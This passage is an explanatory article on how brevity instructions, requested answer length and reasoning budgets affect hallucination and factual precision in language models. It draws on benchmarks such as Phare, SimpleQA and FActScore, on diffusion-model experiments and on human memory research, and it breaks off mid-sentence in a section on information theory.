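The hallucination part of Phare has four kinds of task, in English, French and Spanish. Factuality tasks are ordinary questions drawn from Wikipedia and newspapers. Debunking tasks present a conspiracy theory or a piece of pseudoscience to test whether the model rejects it. Tool tasks test whether a model invents a value that the user has left out. Misinformation tasks turn satire from sites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi, or joke posts from forums, into serious-looking questions. One such question is which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. In a sample wrong answer, a model describes a secret agreement with Italy and gives it a code name.

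The published comparison of instructions uses the misinformation tasks. Le Jeune and colleagues wrote four neutral versions of the prompt, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and four that asked for an answer "briefly" or "in a few words". None gave a word count. Each of 17 models answered about 430 samples with a neutral prompt and 446 with a brief one. Three language models voted on whether each response presented the satire as fact. Giskard's term for the share of responses that did not is "hallucination resistance". This measure differs from accuracy, because a model also passes if it says it has never heard of the event.

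Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the brief prompts, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 Max, showed no clear change. Those three did become worse at debunking when the user sounded confident. All three Claude models in the test did worse with the brief prompts but not when the user sounded confident. So the brevity effect is probably not just a form of a model's tendency to agree with the user.

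Press reports said that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%. The paper plots each model's scores without listing them, but its significance tests allow a rough check of these figures. A 20-point fall on this many samples is far too large to be chance, which matches the paper's p-value of almost zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An 11-point fall for GPT-4o should give a corrected p-value of about 0.001, but the paper reports 0.0079, which corresponds to a fall of about nine points. The press figure may come from a different set of samples, since the paper covers only Giskard's public samples and Giskard also keeps about 6,000 private ones.

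All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models because they expected them to fail in different ways. In December 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) announced a second round with reasoning models, under the subtitle "Reasoning models don't guarantee better security", which is a conclusion about safety in general. The 20% figure comes from the first round and shouldn't be applied to current models.

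### Why a correction takes more words

Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal needs space. A model that has to be brief can either give a short false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful, and in Giskard's tests the models tended to give the false answer. The question about French institutions shows the difference in length:

| Possible response | Words |
|---|---|
| "Italy." | 1 |
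| "No country has announced such a plan." | 7 |
| "No country has announced such a plan. The claim comes from a satirical story, and France's own police and gendarmes protect its institutions." | 23 |

The 23-word version is the most useful to someone who believed the story, and it clearly breaks an instruction to answer in a few words. But the seven-word version and "None that I know of" would both have passed Phare's test, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

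At least two other explanations are possible. A question that begins "Which country" and asks for an answer in a few words suggests that the user wants the name of a country, so the model may supply one even though a denial would also fit in a few words. Or the brief prompt may reduce the computation available to the model, since these models had no hidden reasoning phase in which to work through details that conflict with the story.

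Phare does not separate these explanations, but an experimenter could do so by adding one sentence to the brief prompt that allows a two-word reply: "If the question assumes something false, reply 'false premise'." If this restored most of the lost resistance, the brief prompt had mainly restricted what the model could report or what it seemed to be expected to report. If resistance stayed low, lost computation would be the more likely cause.

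### Fast recognition in people

People make a comparable mistake when they have to recognize something quickly. In a recognition test, people study a list of words or pictures and then decide whether each test item was on it. Some items are lures, which seem familiar but were not on the list. *Similar time course of fast familiarity and slow recollection processes* (Wu, Kavanova and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments that used response signals to make people answer at different moments. As people had longer to answer, they mistakenly accepted more lures at first and then fewer.

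The usual explanation involves two memory processes. Familiarity is a quick sense of having met something before, and recollection is the slower retrieval of details such as when and where. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, familiarity peaked at 600 to 800 milliseconds and recollection at 800 to 1,000. Recollection lets a person reject a lure, for example by remembering that the word came from yesterday's list.

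A diffusion model with constant drift can't produce this rise and fall. The evidence has to favor the wrong response at first and the right one later, so stopping early makes people err toward acceptance. False premises in Phare might work the same way. The French question is made of familiar parts (a real party, real elections, a plausible police operation), and some models may have seen the satirical story itself in training.

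The analogy has limits. Psychologists still disagree about whether familiarity and recollection are two processes or just weak and strong memories. A language model also runs its whole network for every token, including the first, so an instruction to be brief does not interrupt a calculation partway through. If the analogy holds, a model without hidden reasoning should accept fewer false premises as it writes more before answering. Phare's two groups of prompts are too coarse to show such a trend.

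### Answering before reasoning

An instruction to be brief can also cause errors because it tends to make a model with no reasoning phase state its answer first. An ordinary language model can't revise a token once it has written it, so a response that opens with "Yes" has to continue from "Yes". In 2023 Zhang and colleagues described chatbots that gave a wrong yes-or-no answer, for instance about whether a number was prime, and then made up a false calculation to support it, an effect they called snowballing. The chatbots could often identify the false step when asked about it separately. Reasoning models can avoid this problem.

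The effect of order is difficult to isolate in an ordinary language model, because moving the answer to the end also puts more text before it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, avoided this problem by using diffusion language models. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in almost any order. It can therefore settle the answer at the end of the text before it has written the reasoning that precedes it.

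Yeom and colleagues turned 640 grade-school math problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. The layout had 280 blank positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer letter. Without intervention, two of the models typically filled in the letter within the first few of 281 steps. The researchers then blocked the answer position until step 140. For comparison, they instead blocked a single reasoning position that the model would have filled at about the same time as the answer.

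| Accuracy | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer beat delaying a reasoning token by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 percentage points. Every condition had the same amount of space, so the gain came from the order. Dream's gain was large partly because its starting point was low. The ready-made answer slot also encouraged early answers. On competition math problems without a slot, Dream usually fixed its answer after most of the reasoning. The comparison also did not control for the possibility that the answer is an unusually influential token.

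On the competition problems, LLaDA-8B wrote about 80% of its reasoning after it had fixed the answer when it had 256 positions, and only 2% when it had 1,024. With 256 positions, then, most of its reasoning justified an answer it could no longer change. Making the model write roughly from left to right raised accuracy by 9.3 points with 256 positions and by 0.4 points with 1,024. Left-to-right writing with 256 positions scored slightly higher than free order with 512 (29.6% against 27.5%). Dream, by contrast, wrote little after its answer at any length.

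These results suggest that, for an ordinary model without hidden reasoning, "explain briefly, then answer" is safer than "answer, then explain briefly", even if both produce 50 words. They are only indirect evidence, because such a model writes in a fixed order.

### A 26-point gain from brevity

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that brevity can make large models much more accurate. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the questions, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then tested seven models on those 115 questions with prompts that asked for short answers, such as a math solution in under 50 words. The accuracy of the four larger models rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim's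 explanation is that large models elaborate too much and accumulate mistakes.

Hakim chose the 115 questions because large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures reflect a real weakness, but others are accidents of how a model responded to a particular prompt. The accidents are unlikely to recur with a different prompt, so scores should rise toward their usual level (regression to the mean) even if the new prompt does nothing useful. Rerunning an experiment usually exposes this effect, because the accidents don't recur in the control group either. But Hakim's control condition reused the original prompts, and the models always picked the most probable next token, so it largely reproduced the original accidents.

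Chance alone can put small models more than five points ahead of large ones on many questions. In Hakim's figures, large models answer about 79% of ordinary questions correctly and small models about 68%. If every question were equally hard, and 11 large and 10 small models (Hakim's numbers) answered independently at those rates, the small models would still lead by more than five points on about a quarter of the questions. This is only an illustration, because real questions differ in difficulty and real models share mistakes, but Hakim found such a lead on just 7.7% of questions.

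A third prompt in the experiment, which asked for the answer alone with no working, provides a partial test. The large models still rose to 61.7% with this prompt, four-fifths of the improvement they made with the brief prompt. This suggests that much of the gain came from changing the prompt at all, although both prompts also cut verbosity. The best evidence that the brief prompt was useful in itself comes from the small models. They had done unusually well on these questions, so regression to the mean should lower their scores toward 68%. They fell from 84.4% to about 69.5% with the answer-only prompt, but only to 81.3% with the brief prompt.

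The brief prompt may have narrowed the gap between small and large models by making answers easier to score. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt consisted of the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief prompt told the model to give a letter. The scoring software marked a response wrong if it found no answer in it. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. But selecting questions that large models seemed to fail also selects cases where the software misread their answers. The gap shrank most on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 71.4 points to 18.8. A missing letter seems at least as likely as overthinking to explain why a very large model was marked wrong on such easy questions.

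On the yes-or-no reading questions, the gap hardly changed (23.5 points to 24.3). This is weak evidence about the effect of brevity, because the control prompt already required only "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" prompt allowed ten words and a reason.

Selection and answer format could together account for most of the 26 points, but the published figures don't allow an exact split. Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap an upper-bound estimate for a different reason, which is that the four larger models were especially prone to overthinking. Running the brief prompts on all 1,485 questions and asking for a letter in every condition would remove the selection and formatting problems.

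### Trimming text that does no work

Milder requests for brevity seem to do little harm. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six open models 2,017 questions, with and without a remark such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Both versions asked for step-by-step reasoning. On elementary science and grade-school math questions, the remark made responses about a tenth shorter on average and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

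On the hardest set, graduate-level science questions, three of the six models gained roughly three to four points. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency leads to more efficient reasoning. The model with the largest gain doesn't fit that explanation, because its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 38.0% while its responses shrank by less than 1%. The set has only 198 questions, so a gain of four points is about eight questions. None of the three sets tests how models handle false premises.

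In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labeled the parts of 500 responses from ten models and found that the core answer made up only about 42% of the text. Additional information accounted for about 21%, irrelevant text for 18%, explanations for 11.5% and conversational phrases for 5%. The instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened responses by about 60% on average, and their measured quality rose.

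That measure, ROUGE-L, compares the wording of a response with a reference answer, and its formula tends to favor short responses. Suppose the reference is two words long. A correct 50-word response that includes both words has a precision of 2/50 and a recall of 1, for a combined score of about 0.08. The two words alone would score 1, though both responses are correct. ROUGE-L can also miss errors. One of the shortened examples includes advice for an iPhone user to enable Miracast on a television, but iPhones do not support that standard.

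Poddar and colleagues show that models pad their answers, but they don't show that the short versions are as accurate. They also found that the core answer did not come first in about 19% of the responses, usually because the model opened with a pleasantry, so a hard cap could cut off the response before the answer.

### Short notes in Claude Code

The word limits that Anthropic briefly gave Claude Code in April 2026 applied to much newer models than those Phare tested. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and traced the 3% drop to the word limits. The drop appeared in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had added the limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also believed that the wordiness made the model smarter on hard problems.

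A bug in the same product showed more directly what can happen when a model loses its own notes. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The model could no longer read its earlier reasoning when choosing the next step, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A tight word limit on notes could have a similar but weaker effect.

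Anthropic's earlier decision to lower the default effort from high to medium is a different case, because its internal tests had already shown slightly lower performance but much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. When Anthropic reversed the decision, it set the default to high for all its models except Opus 4.7, which it set to the even higher `xhigh`.

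Anthropic initially missed the 3% drop because its first set of evaluations did not include the one that showed it. Although that drop concerned coding, a developer who tests "be brief" only on simple factual questions with true premises could miss the Phare effect in the same way. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

### Which questions brevity harms

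Instructions to be brief reduce accuracy most on questions that need several steps, when the model can work them out only in its answer. When Yeom and colleagues asked LLaDA-8B for only the final answer to grade-school math problems, its median response fell from 277 tokens to 4, and its accuracy fell from 77.7% to 45.7%. Even on Hakim's questions, which favored brevity, large models scored about five points lower with no working than with a little. A reasoning model should lose much less accuracy, because an instruction to be brief usually doesn't affect its hidden reasoning.

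Instructions to be brief can also make answers to questions with a false premise less reliable, at least for the non-reasoning models of early 2025. Hidden reasoning may not fully prevent this, because a model could work out that the premise is false and still give the one-word answer that the prompt seems to call for. Developers can reduce the risk by allowing an exception, for example "Answer in a few words, but point out any mistake in the question." Abstention benchmarks separately measure whether asking for a brief answer makes a model more likely to say "I don't know."

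Brevity should do little harm when the premise is true and the answer takes a single step. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B was asked to convert 29 centimeters to meters. Its default response explained the conversion and worked through the division, while its brief response, "0.29 m", was equally correct. For open-ended questions, a shorter answer can even contain a smaller share of false statements, because the model makes fewer claims.

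## Long answers contain more facts and a larger share of errors

When a language model writes 500 words about someone, it makes several times as many claims as when it writes 100, and a slightly larger share of them are false. Measuring this takes some care because a long answer can contain sixty separate claims.

### How researchers score long answers

To check a long answer, researchers split it into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" contains three atomic facts, one each for Ford's nationality, occupation and date of birth. *FActScore* (2023) set out the best-known way to calculate factual precision from atomic facts. A language model splits the text and checks whether a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports each fact.

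A true fact can fail this check if the source doesn't mention it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of one film, although Flaherty's Wikipedia page did not. Their tool, BAFE, checks a Wikipedia page first, then searches Google for any fact the page doesn't support. On 786 facts that people had also checked, BAFE agreed with the majority human verdict 89% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore.

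The splitting can also go wrong. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that an earlier tool had turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping facts, starting with "Longwood House is a place." FActScore also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. True facts can also combine into a false text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two people called Dick Hanley but can still score 100%, because Wikipedia supports each fact about one Hanley or the other.

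Because precision alone favors very short answers, the F1@K measure gives credit for coverage as well. If an answer contains n facts, of which S are supported, then

- precision P = S / n
- recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or zero if S is zero

K is the number of correct facts beyond which an answer gets no extra credit for more. It is used because nobody can list every fact that belongs in a good answer to an open question. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, as the median number of facts in the answers of all the models they tested.

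The choice of K can decide which answer scores higher. Of the two invented biographies in the first section, the long one has 16 true statements out of 20 and the short one has five out of five. With K = 20, the long biography scores 0.80 and the short one 0.40. With K = 6, the long one scores 0.89 and the short one 0.91. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported facts alongside precision.

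A model can also raise a plain count of correct facts by adding ones that don't answer the question. In early training experiments by Chen and colleagues, one model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. To address this, they had another model judge whether each answer was better overall than a reference answer.

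### Precision from 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. The precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages cover whole answers, so they understate how unreliable the added text is. Suppose, for illustration, that answers contain 12 facts per 100 words, whatever their length.

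| Biographies | 100 words | 500 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 12 | 60 | 48 |
| Correct | 11.3 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Precision | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.5% |

About 89.5% of the facts in the 400 added words are correct. Correct facts rise almost fivefold, but wrong facts rise more than eightfold, and average precision falls by four points. The 89.5% figure doesn't depend much on the assumption about proportions. If the longer biography is padded and contains only 50 facts, about 89% of the added facts are still correct. For the other subjects, about 96.6% of the added facts are correct.

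The difference is much larger for someone who needs a text with no mistakes. If errors were independent, about half of the 100-word biographies would be free of them, but fewer than one in a hundred of the 500-word ones would be. Errors probably cluster in the biographies of obscure people, so the share of long biographies without errors would be higher than this estimate.

### Three explanations for the decline

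Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies. One was error propagation, in which a mistake early in the text leads to more mistakes later. They marked each fact in an answer as 0 if it was supported and 1 if it was not, and calculated how strongly the marks k places apart were correlated:

rₖ = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark of fact t and x̄ is the average mark in that answer. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighboring facts and close to zero for facts farther apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, with correlations of about 0.10 and 0.18 for neighboring facts.

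The researchers also planted errors in the first sentence of each biography, for example giving Harrison Ford's birth date as July 14, 1943, and then had GPT-4o continue the text.

| Precision | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors hardly affected the rest of the text. This is not very surprising, because little else in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born. A false statement that Ford was a surgeon might have caused more errors. The snowballing described in the previous section occurred when a chatbot had to justify a wrong answer, whereas most facts in a biography can be right or wrong independently of each other.

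Another possible cause of the errors was the amount of text the model had already written. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on someone's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The career section's precision was 92.5% after a short section on early life and 92.3% after a long one. When the first section covered personal life, the figures were 92.5% after a short section and 92.8% after a long one. So length alone doesn't seem to make the model less accurate.

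The remaining explanation was fact exhaustion, the idea that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to turn to less certain ones. To test it, the researchers compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided equally between two topics. The single-topic answers, which had to cover their topic in more depth, were less precise for every pair of topics, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with single topics and 88.3% with two; for early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

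By the same calculation as before, the precision of the second 200 words on a topic is about 84% for the first pair and 80% for the second, well below the 89.5% for words added to a general biography. The exhaustion account predicts this gap, because a model writing a general biography can move on to another part of the person's life when it runs short of material. This account is the best supported of the three explanations.

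### Doubts about exhaustion

Zhao and colleagues inferred exhaustion from what GPT-4o wrote because they couldn't inspect what it had stored, and some of their figures suggest a less gradual process. By the calculation above, the second hundred words of a biography are about 89.9% precise and the last three hundred about 89.4%, so almost all of the decline comes right after the opening. The first sentence usually gives someone's nationality, occupation and date of birth, which are easy to get right but make up a smaller share of a longer text. GPT-4o may therefore have had a few very reliable facts, then many less reliable ones that differed little from each other.

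One of the researchers' examples also fits the account poorly. In a 200-word biography, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became chief justice of a high court in 2009, which the researchers marked as wrong. Its 100-word biography gave the date as February 2010. The error was in a fact that the shorter biography had also included, rather than in a more obscure one.

Training results are a stronger reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for precision and for answers that a judge preferred. Averaged over six benchmarks, supported facts per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8. The training supplied no reference facts, so the original model had probably not run out of reliable facts but was failing to select those it had already learned. Even a reward for precision alone raised supported facts to 30.0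 per answer, although it made the answers less helpful.

The wording of a length request can also matter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and added a request for a particular length and structure. The share of responses labeled as hallucinated fell from 83.6% to 12.3% for one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% for another. These results don't contradict the finding about precision, because they are shares of responses, not of facts, and the prompt changed the structure along with the length. But they suggest that a request for length can also change which claims a model makes.

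The length experiment tested only an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a newer model. The nearest evidence from 2026 is mixed. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite doctors' messages to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original was under 200 characters, the rewritten message contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts. For most models, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on these short messages than on long ones, where they added almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision stayed between 90% and 95% for both, so expanding a text does not necessarily make it less accurate.

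*Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests models that research legal questions, found that models with longer answers were more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This is a comparison between models, and the benchmark's explanation is that the more capable ones happened to write more. GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most, at about 2,320. The score also depends on whether an answer contains all the required points, which favors answers that cover more.

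### A length target as a confidence cut-off

Suppose a model could rank everything it might say about a subject by the probability that it is true, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and always included the most probable facts first. An answer with n facts would then have

- expected precision = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- probability that the last fact is true = pₙ

Asking for n facts would be the same as asking for every fact with a probability of at least pₙ. A longer target lowers this cut-off. The cut-off resembles the decision threshold in the speed-accuracy models, except that it determines which facts the language model reports. A shorter target can therefore improve precision without changing the computation behind each fact.

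Whether the last fact is worth including depends on how much harm an error does. If a true fact earns one point and a false one loses k points, adding a fact that is true with probability p raises the expected score when p − k(1 − p) is positive, or when p is greater than k / (1 + k). In GPT-4o's biographies, 89.5% of the facts in the added words are true, so those words are worth including unless a false statement does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as a true one does good. For the second 200 words on early life and personal life, where about 80% of the facts are true, the limit is roughly four times.

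A fixed answer length makes a model include less reliable claims on subjects it knows less about. Suppose a model has 50 claims about a famous physicist, each 98% likely to be true. About a minor composer, it has ten claims at 98%, ten at 80% and thirty guesses at 40%. If it gives its most reliable claims first, a request for 20 yields a precision of 98% for the physicist and 89% for the composer. A request for 50 yields 98% for the physicist and about 60% for the composer. A developer who asks for 500 words on every subject is therefore likely to get guesses about the obscure ones.

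The Llama results show that real models follow this ranking only loosely. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead sets the cut-off directly, by training a model to attach a confidence level to each claim. These levels determine which claims stay in the answer, so its length can vary with the model's knowledge.

### How people decide what to report

People face the same choice when they report from memory. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people at an event. The report is 60% complete and 100% accurate. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, the report is still 60% complete but only 75% accurate. Completeness corresponds to coverage, and accuracy to precision.

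Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, review the experiments behind their account of how people decide which answers to report. In this account, a person retrieves a candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and reports it if that probability passes a criterion, which depends on the rewards for being informative and the penalties for being wrong. People in the experiments first had to answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence, then took the test again with the option to skip questions. The penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a correct one in one group and was ten times as large in another.

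The formula above gives ideal criteria of 50% and 91%. People's actual criteria averaged about 61% and 84%, so they responded to the penalty, but less than they should have. When people had to recall the answers themselves, the option to skip raised accuracy by 64% (in relative terms) and reduced the number of correct answers by 19%. The larger penalty raised accuracy by only another 12% and reduced the number of correct answers by another 10%. Relative to the gain in accuracy, people lost fewer correct answers at first, because they could start by dropping their worst guesses.

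Skipping questions only helps people who can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Another experiment used an ordinary set of questions and a misleading set, on which confidence is a poor guide to being right. When people had to answer everything, they got about 11% or 12% right on each set. When they could skip questions, accuracy rose to 63% on the ordinary set but only to 21% on the misleading one. A length limit has the same weakness, since a model that is most confident about its false facts will keep them in a short answer.

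People can also stay accurate by being less specific. A witness who isn't sure that something happened at 6:20 can say "early in the evening". Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their account to include this choice, which they call control of grain size. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation of Memory* describes a later version, in which people try to satisfy separate criteria for accuracy and informativeness. A request for 500 words is like a strict criterion for informativeness, and a model that follows it may have to give up some accuracy.

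### Coarser answers from models

Models often give more detail than they can support. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first ones had been taken almost two decades earlier. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, note that Bard would have been correct if it had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet.

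In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) measured how much accuracy a model can gain by giving less precise answers. They asked four open models for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people. Ministral 3 3B got 38% of dates right. When the researchers cut its more precise dates down to the year, 75% were right, so many of its wrong answers had contained the correct year.

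A year is less useful than a full date, so they also used a score that rewards specificity. A wrong answer scores −1, an abstention scores 0, and a correct answer scores more the further it narrows down the possibilities. A full date scores 1 and a year about 0.54. Ministral averaged −0.24 with its original answers and 0.15 with years.

They then trained each model to choose its own level of detail. They sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on. If the samples gave different days but the same year, the model learned to answer with the year. Training raised Ministral's score to 0.30, above its score at any fixed level of detail. It worked less well for the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.16 after training but 0.30 with its dates simply cut to the year. On new types of question, the trained Gemma often gave a wrong answer where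 the original had abstained.

Goren and colleagues applied the idea to long answers. Their method splits an answer into atomic facts and asks the model how confident it is in each one. For a doubtful fact, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the method keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. It then puts the text back together. To compare answers, they needed to measure how much information a vaguer fact retains:

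I = 1 − log(number of things the fact is true of) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the fact would lose.

Across five models, including GPT-5.2, making doubtful facts vaguer gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and retained information than deleting them. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the share of unsupported facts was about 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact. Simply telling a model to match its level of detail to its certainty worked less well, with error rates about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact for the same amount of retained information. In Ellinger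 and Groh's tests, the instruction raised Ministral's accuracy on dates by only one point.

A word limit doesn't reliably make a model less specific, because "born in London" is as short as "born in England". Developers who want short and accurate answers may get better results by specifying the level of detail they need, for example by asking for the year of an event instead of its full date.

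## Reasoning budgets and the recall of facts

In experiments, a few hundred tokens of reasoning often help a good deal with factual questions, even one such as the year in which a scientist won a prize, where there seems to be nothing to work out. Much longer reasoning rarely adds correct answers, and in several models it adds wrong ones.

### Fourteen models with more time to think

The broadest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions. SimpleQA has short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric reflects what people type into search engines, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". Most FRAMES questions combine several facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

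The researchers lengthened the reasoning in three ways. They raised the effort level of five OpenAI models and Grok-3 mini. They gave two Gemini 2.5 models budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. They used budget forcing on five open models, adding "Wait" up to 12 times. Most of the models received the standard prompt, which invited them to abstain when unsure.

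Accuracy hardly changed with more reasoning. The model o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but on each of the three sets it got about the same share of questions right at both levels. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly three times as much reasoning. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning more than doubled again.

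The Gemini 2.5 models were the main exception. Their accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over six points between 256 and 1,024 tokens and then stopped rising. They probably gained more from having enough tokens to finish their reasoning than from reasoning at length.

The hallucination rate changed much more than accuracy did. On SimpleQA:

| Model | Increase in reasoning | Change in hallucination rate |
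|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | More than 8 times | Up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | Up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | More than 8 times | Up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | More than 8 times | Up 9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | Down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | Down more than 12 points |

### Where the extra errors came from

To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question at two reasoning levels. On SimpleQA, 95% of the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b gave only at high effort were to questions where it had said "I don't know" at low effort. The figure was above 85% on the other two sets. So the extra reasoning mostly turned abstentions into guesses and seldom replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

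Grok-3 mini, by contrast, answered less often at high effort. Of the SimpleQA questions it no longer got wrong, it abstained on 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained in 88.8% of such cases. Longer reasoning therefore made some models answer more often and others less often, but had little effect on what they could recall.

The invitation to abstain doesn't fully explain the pattern. Without it, GPT-5 and o3-mini still had almost the same accuracy at every effort level, and none of the four retested models showed a steady fall in errors. But error rates started far higher, with Qwen3-8B wrong on more than 90% of questions.

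Using the extra tokens for separate attempts worked better than using them for one long attempt. Zhao and colleagues ran five models up to 15 times per question and took the most common answer. Accuracy again stayed about level for most of the models, but the hallucination rate fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the avoided errors became abstentions. When a model doesn't know a date, its guesses tend to differ between runs, while "I don't know" is always the same, which probably helps it win the vote.

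### An early guess that hardens

The reasoning text of gpt-oss-20b suggests how an abstention becomes a wrong answer at higher reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues asked the model when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, the reasoning text listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities and expressed uncertainty, and the model abstained. At high effort, the text proposed that "maybe" Mylopoulos was recognized in 2005, then cited a CV that might list the date and a web page the model seemed to recall. It ended "fairly sure" of 2005.

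Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake when asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's July 2006 bond, which was $3,000. With 256 tokens, it planned a search it could not run, and then abstained. With 512, it described the results of this imaginary search, in which CNN and *The New York Times* both gave the figure as $2 million.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. As further evidence, they report that on SimpleQA the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but only 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long on average. If the reasoning behind the wrong answers followed that average, the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens at high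 effort as at low effort. It also recurred more often in the longer reasoning, but a longer text has more room for repetition. The individual transcripts are better evidence, since they show the model inventing sources for a date it had first proposed as a guess.

### How much a model can know about a birthday

Zhao and colleagues also use information theory to explain why more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about the true answer A, measured in bits. If there are m equally likely candidates, the entropy is log₂ m, so a birthday, with 365 candidates, has an entropy of about 8.5 bits. The mutual information I(A; X) is the average number of bits of that uncertainty removed by knowing X.

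A closed-book answer comes out of a chain:

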